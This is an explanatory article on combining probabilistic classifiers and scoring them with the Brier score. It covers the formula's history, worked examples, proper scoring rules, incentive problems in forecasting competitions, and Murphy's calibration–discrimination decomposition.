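# Combining Probabilistic Classifiers and Scoring Them with the Brier Score

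## Classifier probabilities and the Brier score

A probabilistic classifier gives a probability for each class a case might belong to, whereas an ordinary classifier gives only a label. For example, a probabilistic spam filter might give a message a 0.93 probability of being spam. The Brier score evaluates such probabilities once the outcomes are known. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950 for forecasts of rain. Clinical researchers now use it to assess models of patient risk, and machine-learning libraries include it.

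A classifier with two classes only needs to give one probability, because the probability of the other class is the remainder. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) follows the usual convention of giving the probability of class 1. With three or more classes, the classifier gives a probability for each class, and these sum to one.

### Several probabilities for one event

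People who need a probability for an event often have several estimates of it. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, treat this as normal in forecasting. In machine learning, the estimates can come from the members of an ensemble (a set of models trained for the same task), repeated samples of a solution, or models acting as judges, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) mention in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The estimates differ because their sources have different information or use it differently. For example, two forecasters may read the same articles about a presidential election but give a candidate different probabilities because they rely on different parts of the articles.

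Picking the source that looks best discards the information in the others, and Satopää and colleagues advise against trying to guess which source is best. Combining means applying a rule that turns all the probabilities into one. The combined probability can have a lower Brier score than any of the individual forecasts.

Which rule to use depends partly on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence, which can't be determined from their probabilities alone. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should put the probability that this is the two-headed coin at 2/3, since that coin was certain to land heads and the fair one had only an even chance. Now suppose two forecasters both report 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the second report adds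 no information, and the combined forecast should stay at 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the same coin, it landed heads twice, and the combined forecast should be 4/5.

The right way to combine probabilities also depends on what they are probabilities of. Tammet and colleagues give the example of two reports, 0.3 and 0.8. If a question has two equally likely readings, and each number is the probability under one of them, the answer is the average, 0.55. If the numbers are the probabilities of two independent events, either of which would be enough to cause the outcome, the answer is 0.86.

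### Base rate, odds, log-odds and calibration

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs. If it rains on 3 days in 10, the base rate of rain is 0.3. A forecaster can state the base rate without knowing anything specific about today, so it is a natural baseline for judging forecasters who claim to know more.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The coin forecasts of 2/3 and 4/5 correspond to odds of 2 and 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of one half has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0; a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.20, and 0.1 has odds of 1/9 and log-odds of about −2.20. The log-odds scale is symmetric about a probability of one half and has no upper or lower limit. It also spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example,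 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.01, but their log-odds differ by about 2.3.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Lane's example, if ten cases all receive 0.7 and seven of them turn out as forecast, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those cases. Calibration can be judged only over groups of cases. A single case forecast at 0.7 ends in 1 or 0, an error of 0.3 or 0.7, and neither result shows that the forecast was wrong. Many classifiers are badly calibrated. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as unrelated within each class, produces numbers that look like probabilities, but Lane notes that they do not match the frequencies well. This matters more when such numbers are combined, because a rule that uses them uncorrected carries their error into the result.

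### Brier's formula and its two versions

By 1950 meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to score weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed the complaint that the forecasts with the best scores were not always the most useful. A forecaster who noticed this could ignore the scores, or could resort to "hedging" or "playing the system" and predict something other than what he thought would occur. Brier added that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He thought this was difficult in general, perhaps impossible, but believed it could be done when the forecasts were probabilities.

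Take n occasions and r classes, exactly one of which occurs each time. Let fᵢⱼ be the probability that the forecaster gives to class j on occasion i, and let Eᵢⱼ be 1 if class j occurred on that occasion and 0 if it did not. Brier's score is

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

A forecaster who always gives probability 1 to the class that occurs scores 0. The worst possible forecast gives probability 1 to a class that does not occur. This adds 1 to the score for that class and another 1 for the class that did occur, which had probability 0, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. Brier only ever called this measure the P score. Glahn, in *Remarks preceding the award to Glenn W Brier*, attributed this to modesty.

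With two classes, half of the sum is redundant. If f is the probability of rain, and E is 1 when it rains, then the entries for no rain are 1 − f and 1 − E. Their difference is (1 − f) − (1 − E) = −(f − E), and its square is (f − E)² again. Every occasion therefore counts the same squared gap twice. Dropping the repeat gives the binary version,

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability of the event and yᵢ is 1 or 0. It runs from 0 to 1, and it is exactly half of Brier's original. Sangster (1986), in *Why the Brier Score Is a "Proper" Scoring System*, gives this form for the rain forecasts of the National Weather Service, whose forecasters chose from twelve allowed values between 0 and 1. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the same formula for clinical research.

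Both versions are still in use. By default, the *brier_score_loss* function in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, halves the score for two classes and keeps the range of 0 to 2 for three or more. In the documentation's example, the same four forecasts score 0.0375 with the halving and 0.075 without it. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) instead divides Brier's sum by the number of classes, which matches the binary version for two classes but gives a third of Brier's figure for three. A few authors also reverse the sign so that higher is better, which Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, describes as the rarer choice. A published score of 0.2 can therefore be respectable or poor depending on the convention used. For a yes-or-no event, "Brier score" usually means the binary version.

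### Ten forecasts of rain

Brier illustrated the formula with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of those occasions. The squared differences between forecast and outcome, summed over both classes, total 1.9, so P is 0.19, or 0.095 on the binary scale.

Brier compared that figure with the score of a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another and so repeats the same forecast ten times. The best probability of rain to repeat is the observed frequency, 0.3. Each rainy occasion then scores 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 and each dry one scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The average over three rainy and seven dry occasions is 0.42, more than twice the score of the real forecasts.

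Forecasters don't know the frequency in advance. One who relied on past records and said 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Brier thought a forecaster who said 0.3 deserved the small improvement from 0.44 to 0.42 for recognising that the period would be wetter than usual, even without knowing which occasions would be wet.

Declaring "no rain" with probability 1 on all ten occasions would have done much worse, scoring 0.60 despite being right seven times. Brier warned that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, is "fooling nobody but himself". On average, a forecaster gets the lowest score by reporting honest probabilities.

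Brier also checked calibration on a longer run of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 0.2, and only half the time when it was 0.8 or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the high forecasts were much too high, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

### Six cases and two classifiers

In an example with six cases, the event happened in two and did not happen in the other four. Classifiers A and B each gave a probability for every case beforehand.

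| Case | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.3333 | | 0.1450 | | 0.1717 |

A's squared errors add up to 0.87 and B's to 1.03. Dividing by six gives binary Brier scores of 0.1450 for A and 0.1717 for B.

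The base rate is 2/6, or one third. Forecasting one third for every case scores (2/3)² = 4/9 for each event that happened and (1/3)² = 1/9 for each that did not, and the mean over the six cases is 0.2222. Hoessly's general formula for a constant forecast of the base rate is the base rate minus its square, here 1/3 − 1/9. Always forecasting one half scores 0.25 whatever happens. Both classifiers do better than either constant forecast.

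The constant forecast's score depends on the base rate, however. If the event occurred in only a tenth of cases, a constant forecast of 0.1 would score 0.09 despite having no skill, which is lower than A's 0.1450. Hoessly therefore warns against comparing Brier scores from different sets of cases. A and B were scored on the same six cases, so their scores are comparable.

Squared units are hard to picture, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, suggests taking the square root. For A the root is 0.38, the same as for a forecaster who said 62% for every event that happened and 38% for every event that did not. For B it is 0.41. The gap of 0.027 between A and B may look slight, but gaps between serious forecasters can be smaller. When that post appeared, the leaders on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting, were a group of people with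 outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They scored 0.086 and the best language models scored 0.103, after adjusting for question difficulty.

A and B have the same accuracy, which is the share of labels that match the outcomes. To compute it, we label each case "yes" if its probability is at or above a threshold, usually one half, and "no" if it is below. Both classifiers label cases 1, 2 and 6 "yes" and cases 3, 4 and 5 "no". Both are wrong only about case 6, so each has an accuracy of 5/6. Because their labels are identical, no other measure computed from those labels could distinguish the two classifiers either. Tammet and colleagues make the same observation about rules for combining, noting that 0.55 and 0.86 are very different probabilities but lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half.

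Many researchers nevertheless report accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers, with a share above 50%, at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which deals with fairness and accountability. The Brier score and related measures were below 15%.

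When a classifier gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, its Brier score equals its share of errors, because each right answer scores 0 and each wrong one scores 1. Rounding A's or B's forecasts to 0 or 1 would give a score of 1/6, or 0.1667. A's actual score is lower, and therefore better, while B's is slightly higher. B's forecast of 0.8 instead of 1 on case 6 reduced its total squared error by 0.36, but its forecasts on the other five cases, where certainty would have been right, added 0.39.

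Six cases are far too few to settle which classifier is better. If the event had happened in case 6, A would have scored 0.0783 and B 0.0717, so B would have had the better score instead of A. As the table stands, B's forecasts were closer to the outcomes than A's in cases 2 and 4, which is a reason to keep them even for someone who prefers A.

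## Why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. Statisticians call such a score proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. Her expected score is q times her score if the event happens, plus 1 − q times her score if it doesn't. A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a better expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the word to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea to I. J. Good in 1952.

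### The expected score

If the event happens, the binary Brier score is (1 − p)². If it does not, the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last step adds and subtracts q². *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the same proof for its benchmark of AI forecasting agents.

The first part, q(1 − q), does not contain p, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. It is the expected score that remains when she reports the true probability, q. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is one half, and is zero only when q is 0 or 1. Perfect forecasts therefore usually score well above zero. When Hoessly simulated patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and gave each the correct forecast, the median Brier score was 0.167.

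The second part, (p − q)², is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A report that is off by 0.1 in either direction adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the value of q. Doubling the error quadruples the penalty. Small errors therefore add little. When Hoessly added random errors of up to 0.2 to the perfect forecasts, the median score rose only to 0.179.

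When q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, and a report of 1 has 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. The report of 0.9 does better than the honest one in the seven cases out of ten where the event happens, scoring 0.01 against 0.09. In the other three it scores 0.81 against 0.49, which more than cancels the gain. Its expected score is no better than that of a report of 0.5, which always scores 0.25.

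### Absolute error and accuracy

The squares are essential. Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, seems a more natural measure, but its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

This is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at one end. For q = 0.7, it falls from 0.7 at a report of 0 to 0.3 at a report of 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a forecaster judged this way should always report 0 or 1, unless she believes the probability is exactly one half, in which case all reports do equally well.

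The table gives the expected scores when q is 0.7. Its last column is the expected share of wrong labels, which is one minus accuracy.

| Report | Brier score | Absolute error | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.246 | 0.496 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

The same thing happens with actual outcomes in the six-case example. Rounding all of Classifier A's forecasts to 0 or 1 would lower its mean absolute error from 0.317 to 0.167 but worsen its Brier score.

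Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster maximizes expected accuracy by reporting the probability they believe, but any other report on the same side of one half does equally well. Accuracy therefore gives a forecaster no reason to work out whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

Rescaling a proper score can also make it improper. A Brier skill score is 1 − B/R, where B is the forecaster's Brier score and R is the score of a reference forecast. If R comes from a base rate fixed in advance, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But people often compute R from the base rate of the outcomes they are scoring, and then a forecaster can gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Murphy showed in 1973 that this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

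### Every proper score comes from a convex function

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and one construction produces them all. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised them for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the general theory. Leonard Savage gave the best-known version in 1971. These authors treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. We change the sign at the end to return to the convention used here.

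For a fixed report p, the expected reward is q times the reward if the event happens, plus 1 − q times the reward if it does not, where q is the true probability. Its graph against q is a straight line, and each possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule, the line for the honest report, p = q, is the highest at q. The honest forecaster's expected reward, G(q), therefore follows the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards.

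The argument also runs in reverse. Draw any convex curve G and give each report p the line that touches the curve at p. A convex curve never dips below such a tangent, so at any q no line is higher than the honest one. Where G has slope G′(p), the rewards are the heights of the tangent at its two ends:

reward if the event happens = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

reward if it does not = G(p) − pG′(p)

The expected loss from reporting p when the probability is q is the gap between the curve and the tangent at q:

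G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)(q − p)

This gap is called a Bregman divergence. If G is strictly convex, the tangent at p touches it only at p, and the rule is strictly proper. For accuracy, G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at one half. Reports on the same side of one half share a tangent and therefore have the same expected accuracy.

Any convex function G gives a proper scoring rule that rewards a forecast p with G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens and G(p) − pG′(p) if it doesn't. The Brier score comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p), whose slope is 2p − 1, so the two rewards are −(1 − p)² and −p². If the event's true probability is q, forecasting p instead of q lowers the expected reward by (p − q)², so a forecaster does best by reporting q.

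The logarithmic score comes from G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Its slope is the log-odds of q, and the rewards are ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. With the sign changed, the score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The gap is then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When q is 0.7, the expected logarithmic score is 0.611 for an honest report and 0.765 for a report of 0.9. For a report of 1 it is infinite, because there is a 30% chance that something happens to which the forecaster gave no probability at all.

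### How the Brier and logarithmic scores differ

The Brier score penalizes misreported probabilities symmetrically. Reporting 0.9 when the probability is 0.7 raises the expected score by as much as reporting 0.7 when it is 0.9. With the logarithmic score, the first mistake raises the expected loss by 0.154 and the second by 0.116. Savage showed that a loss for a yes-or-no event can be symmetric in this way only if it is based on the squared distance between the two probabilities. The Brier score is also bounded, so no single forecast can score worse than 1.

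The logarithmic score is distinctive because it depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred. With two classes, every score has this property, since the probability of one class fixes that of the other. With three, scores can differ. Suppose class 1 occurs, and one forecaster gave the classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 while another gave 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both have a logarithmic score of 0.51, but on Brier's original scale the first scores 0.32 and the second 0.24, because the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability between the other two classes. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability placed on the truth should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery consider that open to debate. For quantities such as temperature, atmospheric scientists have wanted scores that give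 credit for near misses, which a score that depends only on the probability of the actual outcome cannot do.

The two scores also penalize confident mistakes very differently. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.01, another gives it 0.001, and the event happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A single forecast of 0 for an event that then happens makes the average logarithmic score infinite. Whether that is a fault depends on what decisions the forecasts are for.

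Strictly proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score gives 0.51 the better expected score, because it is 0.19 from the true probability and 0.9 is 0.2 away. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, favours 0.9. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because the rules' expected scores rank the two forecasters differently.

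### Prizes for first place

The proof shows that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score, on questions she did not choose, should report the probabilities she believes. This is narrower than the common claim that a proper score makes forecasters honest.

Paying forecasters money complicates the first condition. If a sponsor pays more for a lower Brier score, a risk-averse forecaster will report probabilities closer to one half than she believes, because a report of one half earns the same payment whatever happens. The sponsor can avoid this by rewarding lower scores with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize, because anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of it.

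Competition does more to discourage honest reports. Witkowski and colleagues note that payment by score is rare outside laboratories and most real settings are contests in which only the top places count. In their example, one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and another believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Reporting 0.95 would worsen her expected Brier score by only 0.0225 but quadruple her chance of winning. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who care about beating a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1 in this way.

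Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the US college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the problem need not fade when there are many questions, contrary to what organisers have tended to assume. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the others know nothing and always report 0.5. Suppose the more likely outcome of each event has probability 0.9. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 0.9, he beats the others when the likely outcome occurs in more than 70% of events. If he reports 0.7, he needs it to occur in only more than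 60%. The leader should therefore move his reports towards the others' to protect his lead, while those behind have reason to exaggerate.

The leader gains very little by misreporting here. If his rivals all report one half on each of the 32 events, an honest leader would lose less than once in a thousand contests. But he has no reason to forgo even a small gain, so the organiser gets a forecast of 0.7 from somebody who knows that the probability is 0.9. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks that either could win and is unsure enough about what the other will report. These conditions seem more likely to hold in a contest with a moderate number of questions than in a very long one, where the better forecaster builds a clear lead.

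Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best in every situation if it picks the winner without any element of chance. Their remedy is a lottery. It builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who proposed paying each forecaster the difference between her own score and the average of everyone else's. In the lottery, that difference shifts her chance of winning. With n forecasters and the Brier score,

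chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (others' average Brier score − own Brier score)

A forecaster cannot change the others' average, so the best she can do is minimise her own expected score. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95.

The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins. With n entrants, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of a hundred forecasters has at most a 2% chance. A second version holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. Honesty is still optimal as long as contestants regard the events as unrelated. Both versions need a bounded score, which rules out the logarithmic score. According to Monroe and colleagues, organisers have rarely adopted either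 version, and most still give the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score.

### Choosing which questions to answer

The other condition fails on any platform that averages a forecaster's scores and lets her skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out which questions she should skip to improve her average. Suppose her average Brier score is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8. If a question's true probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even someone who knows that probability exactly has an expected score above 0.16. Answering it therefore makes her average worse in expectation, even where the likelier outcome would improve it. If she would forecast between 0.4 and 0.6, her average is certain to get worse, because even the better outcome scores more than 0.16. If she skips these questions, her average will make her look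 more accurate than she is, even if all her forecasts are honest.

Some platforms compare each forecaster with the crowd instead. This removes the advantage of easy questions but creates other problems. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event will not happen, her forecast of 0% beats the crowd's score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering this question would lower a good forecaster's average lead. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them solves that problem, but makes it worthwhile to copy the crowd's average on every question, even those a forecaster knows nothing about, because the average forecast scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. The copies then slow the crowd's response to news. Any comparison with others also gives forecasters a reason to keep what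 they know to themselves, and Sempere and Lawsen suspect that this is why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have blank comments.

The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer the same questions. Where that is impractical, an organiser can give anyone who skips a question the median score of those who answered it. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, did this. Under this rule, forecasters gain by answering questions on which they expect to beat the median, which is roughly what the organiser wants. Organisers can also give important questions more weight, so that small corrections to forecasts on those questions are worth making.

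### Scoring models

Most probabilistic classifiers do not compete for prizes, but a proper score is still useful for training them. Engineers can train a model by choosing the parameters that minimise its average Brier score on past outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery explain that if the score is strictly proper and the model can represent the truth, parameters chosen this way approach the true ones as the data grow. Maximum likelihood, the standard method in statistics, is the case in which the score is logarithmic. If the model cannot represent the truth, two proper scores can lead to different parameters, because each measures the remaining error by its own divergence.

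Under a proper score, no set of forecasts has a better expected score than the true probabilities, regardless of why a model gave the forecasts it did. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov chose to evaluate AI agents by the Brier score rather than by the profit they would make trading on a prediction market, because profit also depends on timing and bet size. They also report how much each agent's score improves on that of the market price. Subtracting the market's score keeps the measure proper because the agent cannot change the price it is compared with.

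The same incentive problems arise when developers compete for a place on a leaderboard. Landgraf, for example, used statistical models to produce his entry but tuned it to win. A proper score also can't make up for poorly chosen questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, and finds little evidence that doing well on current benchmarks carries over to other forecasting.

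### The "true probability" of a one-off event

We used a probability q in the derivation without explaining what it means. For a coin that we can flip a thousand times, q is close to a frequency. But an election happens only once, and there are at least three ways to understand its q.

Jolliffe and Stephenson take q to be the forecaster's own belief. They consider "true probability" a misleading name for it, since another forecaster may have a different q for the same event. The claim about honesty needs only this reading of q, because it concerns only the score a forecaster expects to receive.

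Hoessly instead treats each patient's outcome as a random draw with that patient's own risk, which nobody can observe directly. A forecast can then be wrong even if the forecaster believes it. Witkowski and colleagues also use a hidden probability, and allow it to be 0 or 1 if the outcome was already settled.

Monroe and colleagues define the true probability as what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing every forecaster's evidence. This reading suits combining forecasts, and the coin example from the first section shows how it differs from the others. Two forecasters have each seen a separate flip land heads, and each puts the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. By her own belief, each is exactly right and expects a score of 2/9, or 0.222. Somebody who saw both flips would put the probability at 4/5 and expect a report of 2/3 to score 0.178, of which 0.018 is a penalty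 for missing the second flip. The coin either has two heads or does not, and if the true probability q is therefore 1 or 0, there is no noise and the whole score is error.

The algebra is the same each time, but the noise that "nobody can remove" depends on what evidence the forecaster has. Before any coin is flipped, a forecaster who will see one flip can expect a Brier score of 0.167, while one who will see two can expect 0.100.

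## Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

The previous section split the expected Brier score with the help of a true probability that nobody can observe. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the actual score using only forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The miscalibration term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and it raises the Brier score. The discrimination term measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is frequent from cases where it is rare, and it lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes.

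### Deriving Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to 50 cases, of which 15 turn out to be events, and 0.8 to another 50, of which 35 do. Group the cases by forecast. In a group with forecast p and observed frequency o, the algebra of the expected score applies again, with o in place of the true probability, so the group's average score is

(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here the frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7. Each forecast is off by 0.1, so both groups score 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22.

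The average of (p − o)² over all cases is the miscalibration. The other part, o(1 − o), is the variance of the outcomes within a group. If ō is the base rate, the variance of all the outcomes together is ō(1 − ō), and this equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' frequencies. With nₖ cases in group k, and n in total, the score is therefore

(1/n) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

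The base rate in the example is 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Both frequencies are 0.2 away from the base rate, so the discrimination is 0.04. The total is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* replaces Murphy's long derivation of these terms with a comparison of three Brier scores. The forecasts as issued score 0.22. Replacing each forecast with the frequency in its group, 0.3 or 0.7, would lower the score to 0.21, and this reduction of 0.01 is the miscalibration. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25, which is 0.04 higher than the corrected forecasts, and this difference is the discrimination. Replacing forecasts with group frequencies is a simple form of recalibration, which adjusts forecasts using a function fitted to past outcomes so that they match observed frequencies.

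### Older names for the terms

Murphy called miscalibration "reliability", although a high value means the forecasts are unreliable, and he called discrimination "resolution". In 1963, Sanders had split the score into only two parts, miscalibration and the average variance within groups. He also called the second part "resolution", but unlike Murphy's resolution, it is better when low. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) therefore distinguishes "Sanders resolution" from "Murphy resolution". Many later papers, including *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026), call Sanders resolution "refinement".

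| Term | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.01 | Reliability, calibration score, MCB |
| Discrimination | 0.04 | Resolution, Murphy resolution, DSC |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | Outcome variance, UNC |
| Uncertainty minus discrimination | 0.21 | Refinement, Sanders resolution |

Even these names vary between papers, so it is safest to check the formula. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, calls Sanders's term "sharpness" and uses "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts.

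### Calibrated but useless

A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, though people often say it does. In the example, a forecaster who said 0.5 for all 100 cases would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them were events, but would score 0.25. The forecaster who said 0.2 and 0.8 was slightly overconfident but scored 0.22. Those forecasts were more useful because they identified which cases were more likely to be events.

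Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) give a starker example in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. Half of all cases have a 0.9 chance of the event and half have a 0.1 chance. A classifier that ignores the difference and always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Ignoring the difference adds 0.16 to the score, since a classifier that predicted 0.9 and 0.1 for the right cases would score 0.09. Recalibration can't remove the 0.16 because it uses only the classifier's output, which is the same for every case. Calibration checks don't reveal the loss either. Measuring it requires estimating each case's probability given all its features.

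Discrimination alone is not enough either. Yates imagines an analyst who forecasts the probability that the Dow Jones average will rise, rounded to tenths. The analyst uses even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) whenever the average goes on to rise and odd tenths whenever it does not. The forecasts make no sense as probabilities, but they discriminate perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern could recalibrate them to 0 and 1.

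### Reliability diagrams and bins

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency for each forecast value against the forecast itself. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The points in the example are at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.7), and the line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Miscalibration is the mean squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of cases. Discrimination is the same weighted mean, but with distances measured to a horizontal line at the base rate.

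The diagram is easy to draw for forecasters who use a few round numbers, but most classifiers rarely give the same probability twice. If every forecast is different, each group contains one case, and its frequency is 0 or 1. Murphy's formula then makes miscalibration equal to the whole Brier score and discrimination equal to the uncertainty, however good or bad the forecasts are.

The usual solution is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event occurred in that bin. But the results depend on the choice of bins. Classifier A from the six-case example had a Brier score of 0.1450, and the uncertainty term was 0.2222.

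| Bins for A's forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Total with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1450 | 0.2222 | 0.1450 |
| Two of equal width | 0.0294 | 0.1111 | 0.1406 |
| Three of equal width | 0.0375 | 0.0556 | 0.2042 |

A's discrimination halves when the number of bins goes from two to three. The three terms also add up to the wrong total, because binning replaces each forecast with the average of its bin, and the terms sum to the score of those averages. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the discrepancy has two parts, the variance of the forecasts within bins and their covariance with the outcomes there. When they scored 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific, the actual Brier score was 0.19, and with few bins the sum of the usual three terms exceeded it by up to 25%. They add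 the discrepancy to discrimination, whereas Siegert's method adds it to miscalibration.

No number of bins is clearly right. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) explains that forecasts that are too high can cancel out ones that are too low within a wide bin, while narrow bins hold too few cases to give a steady frequency. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same rain forecasts in reliability diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the diagrams looked drastically different.

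### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often report a single number from such bins, the expected calibration error. It is the average absolute gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. In the example with 100 forecasts, it is 0.1.

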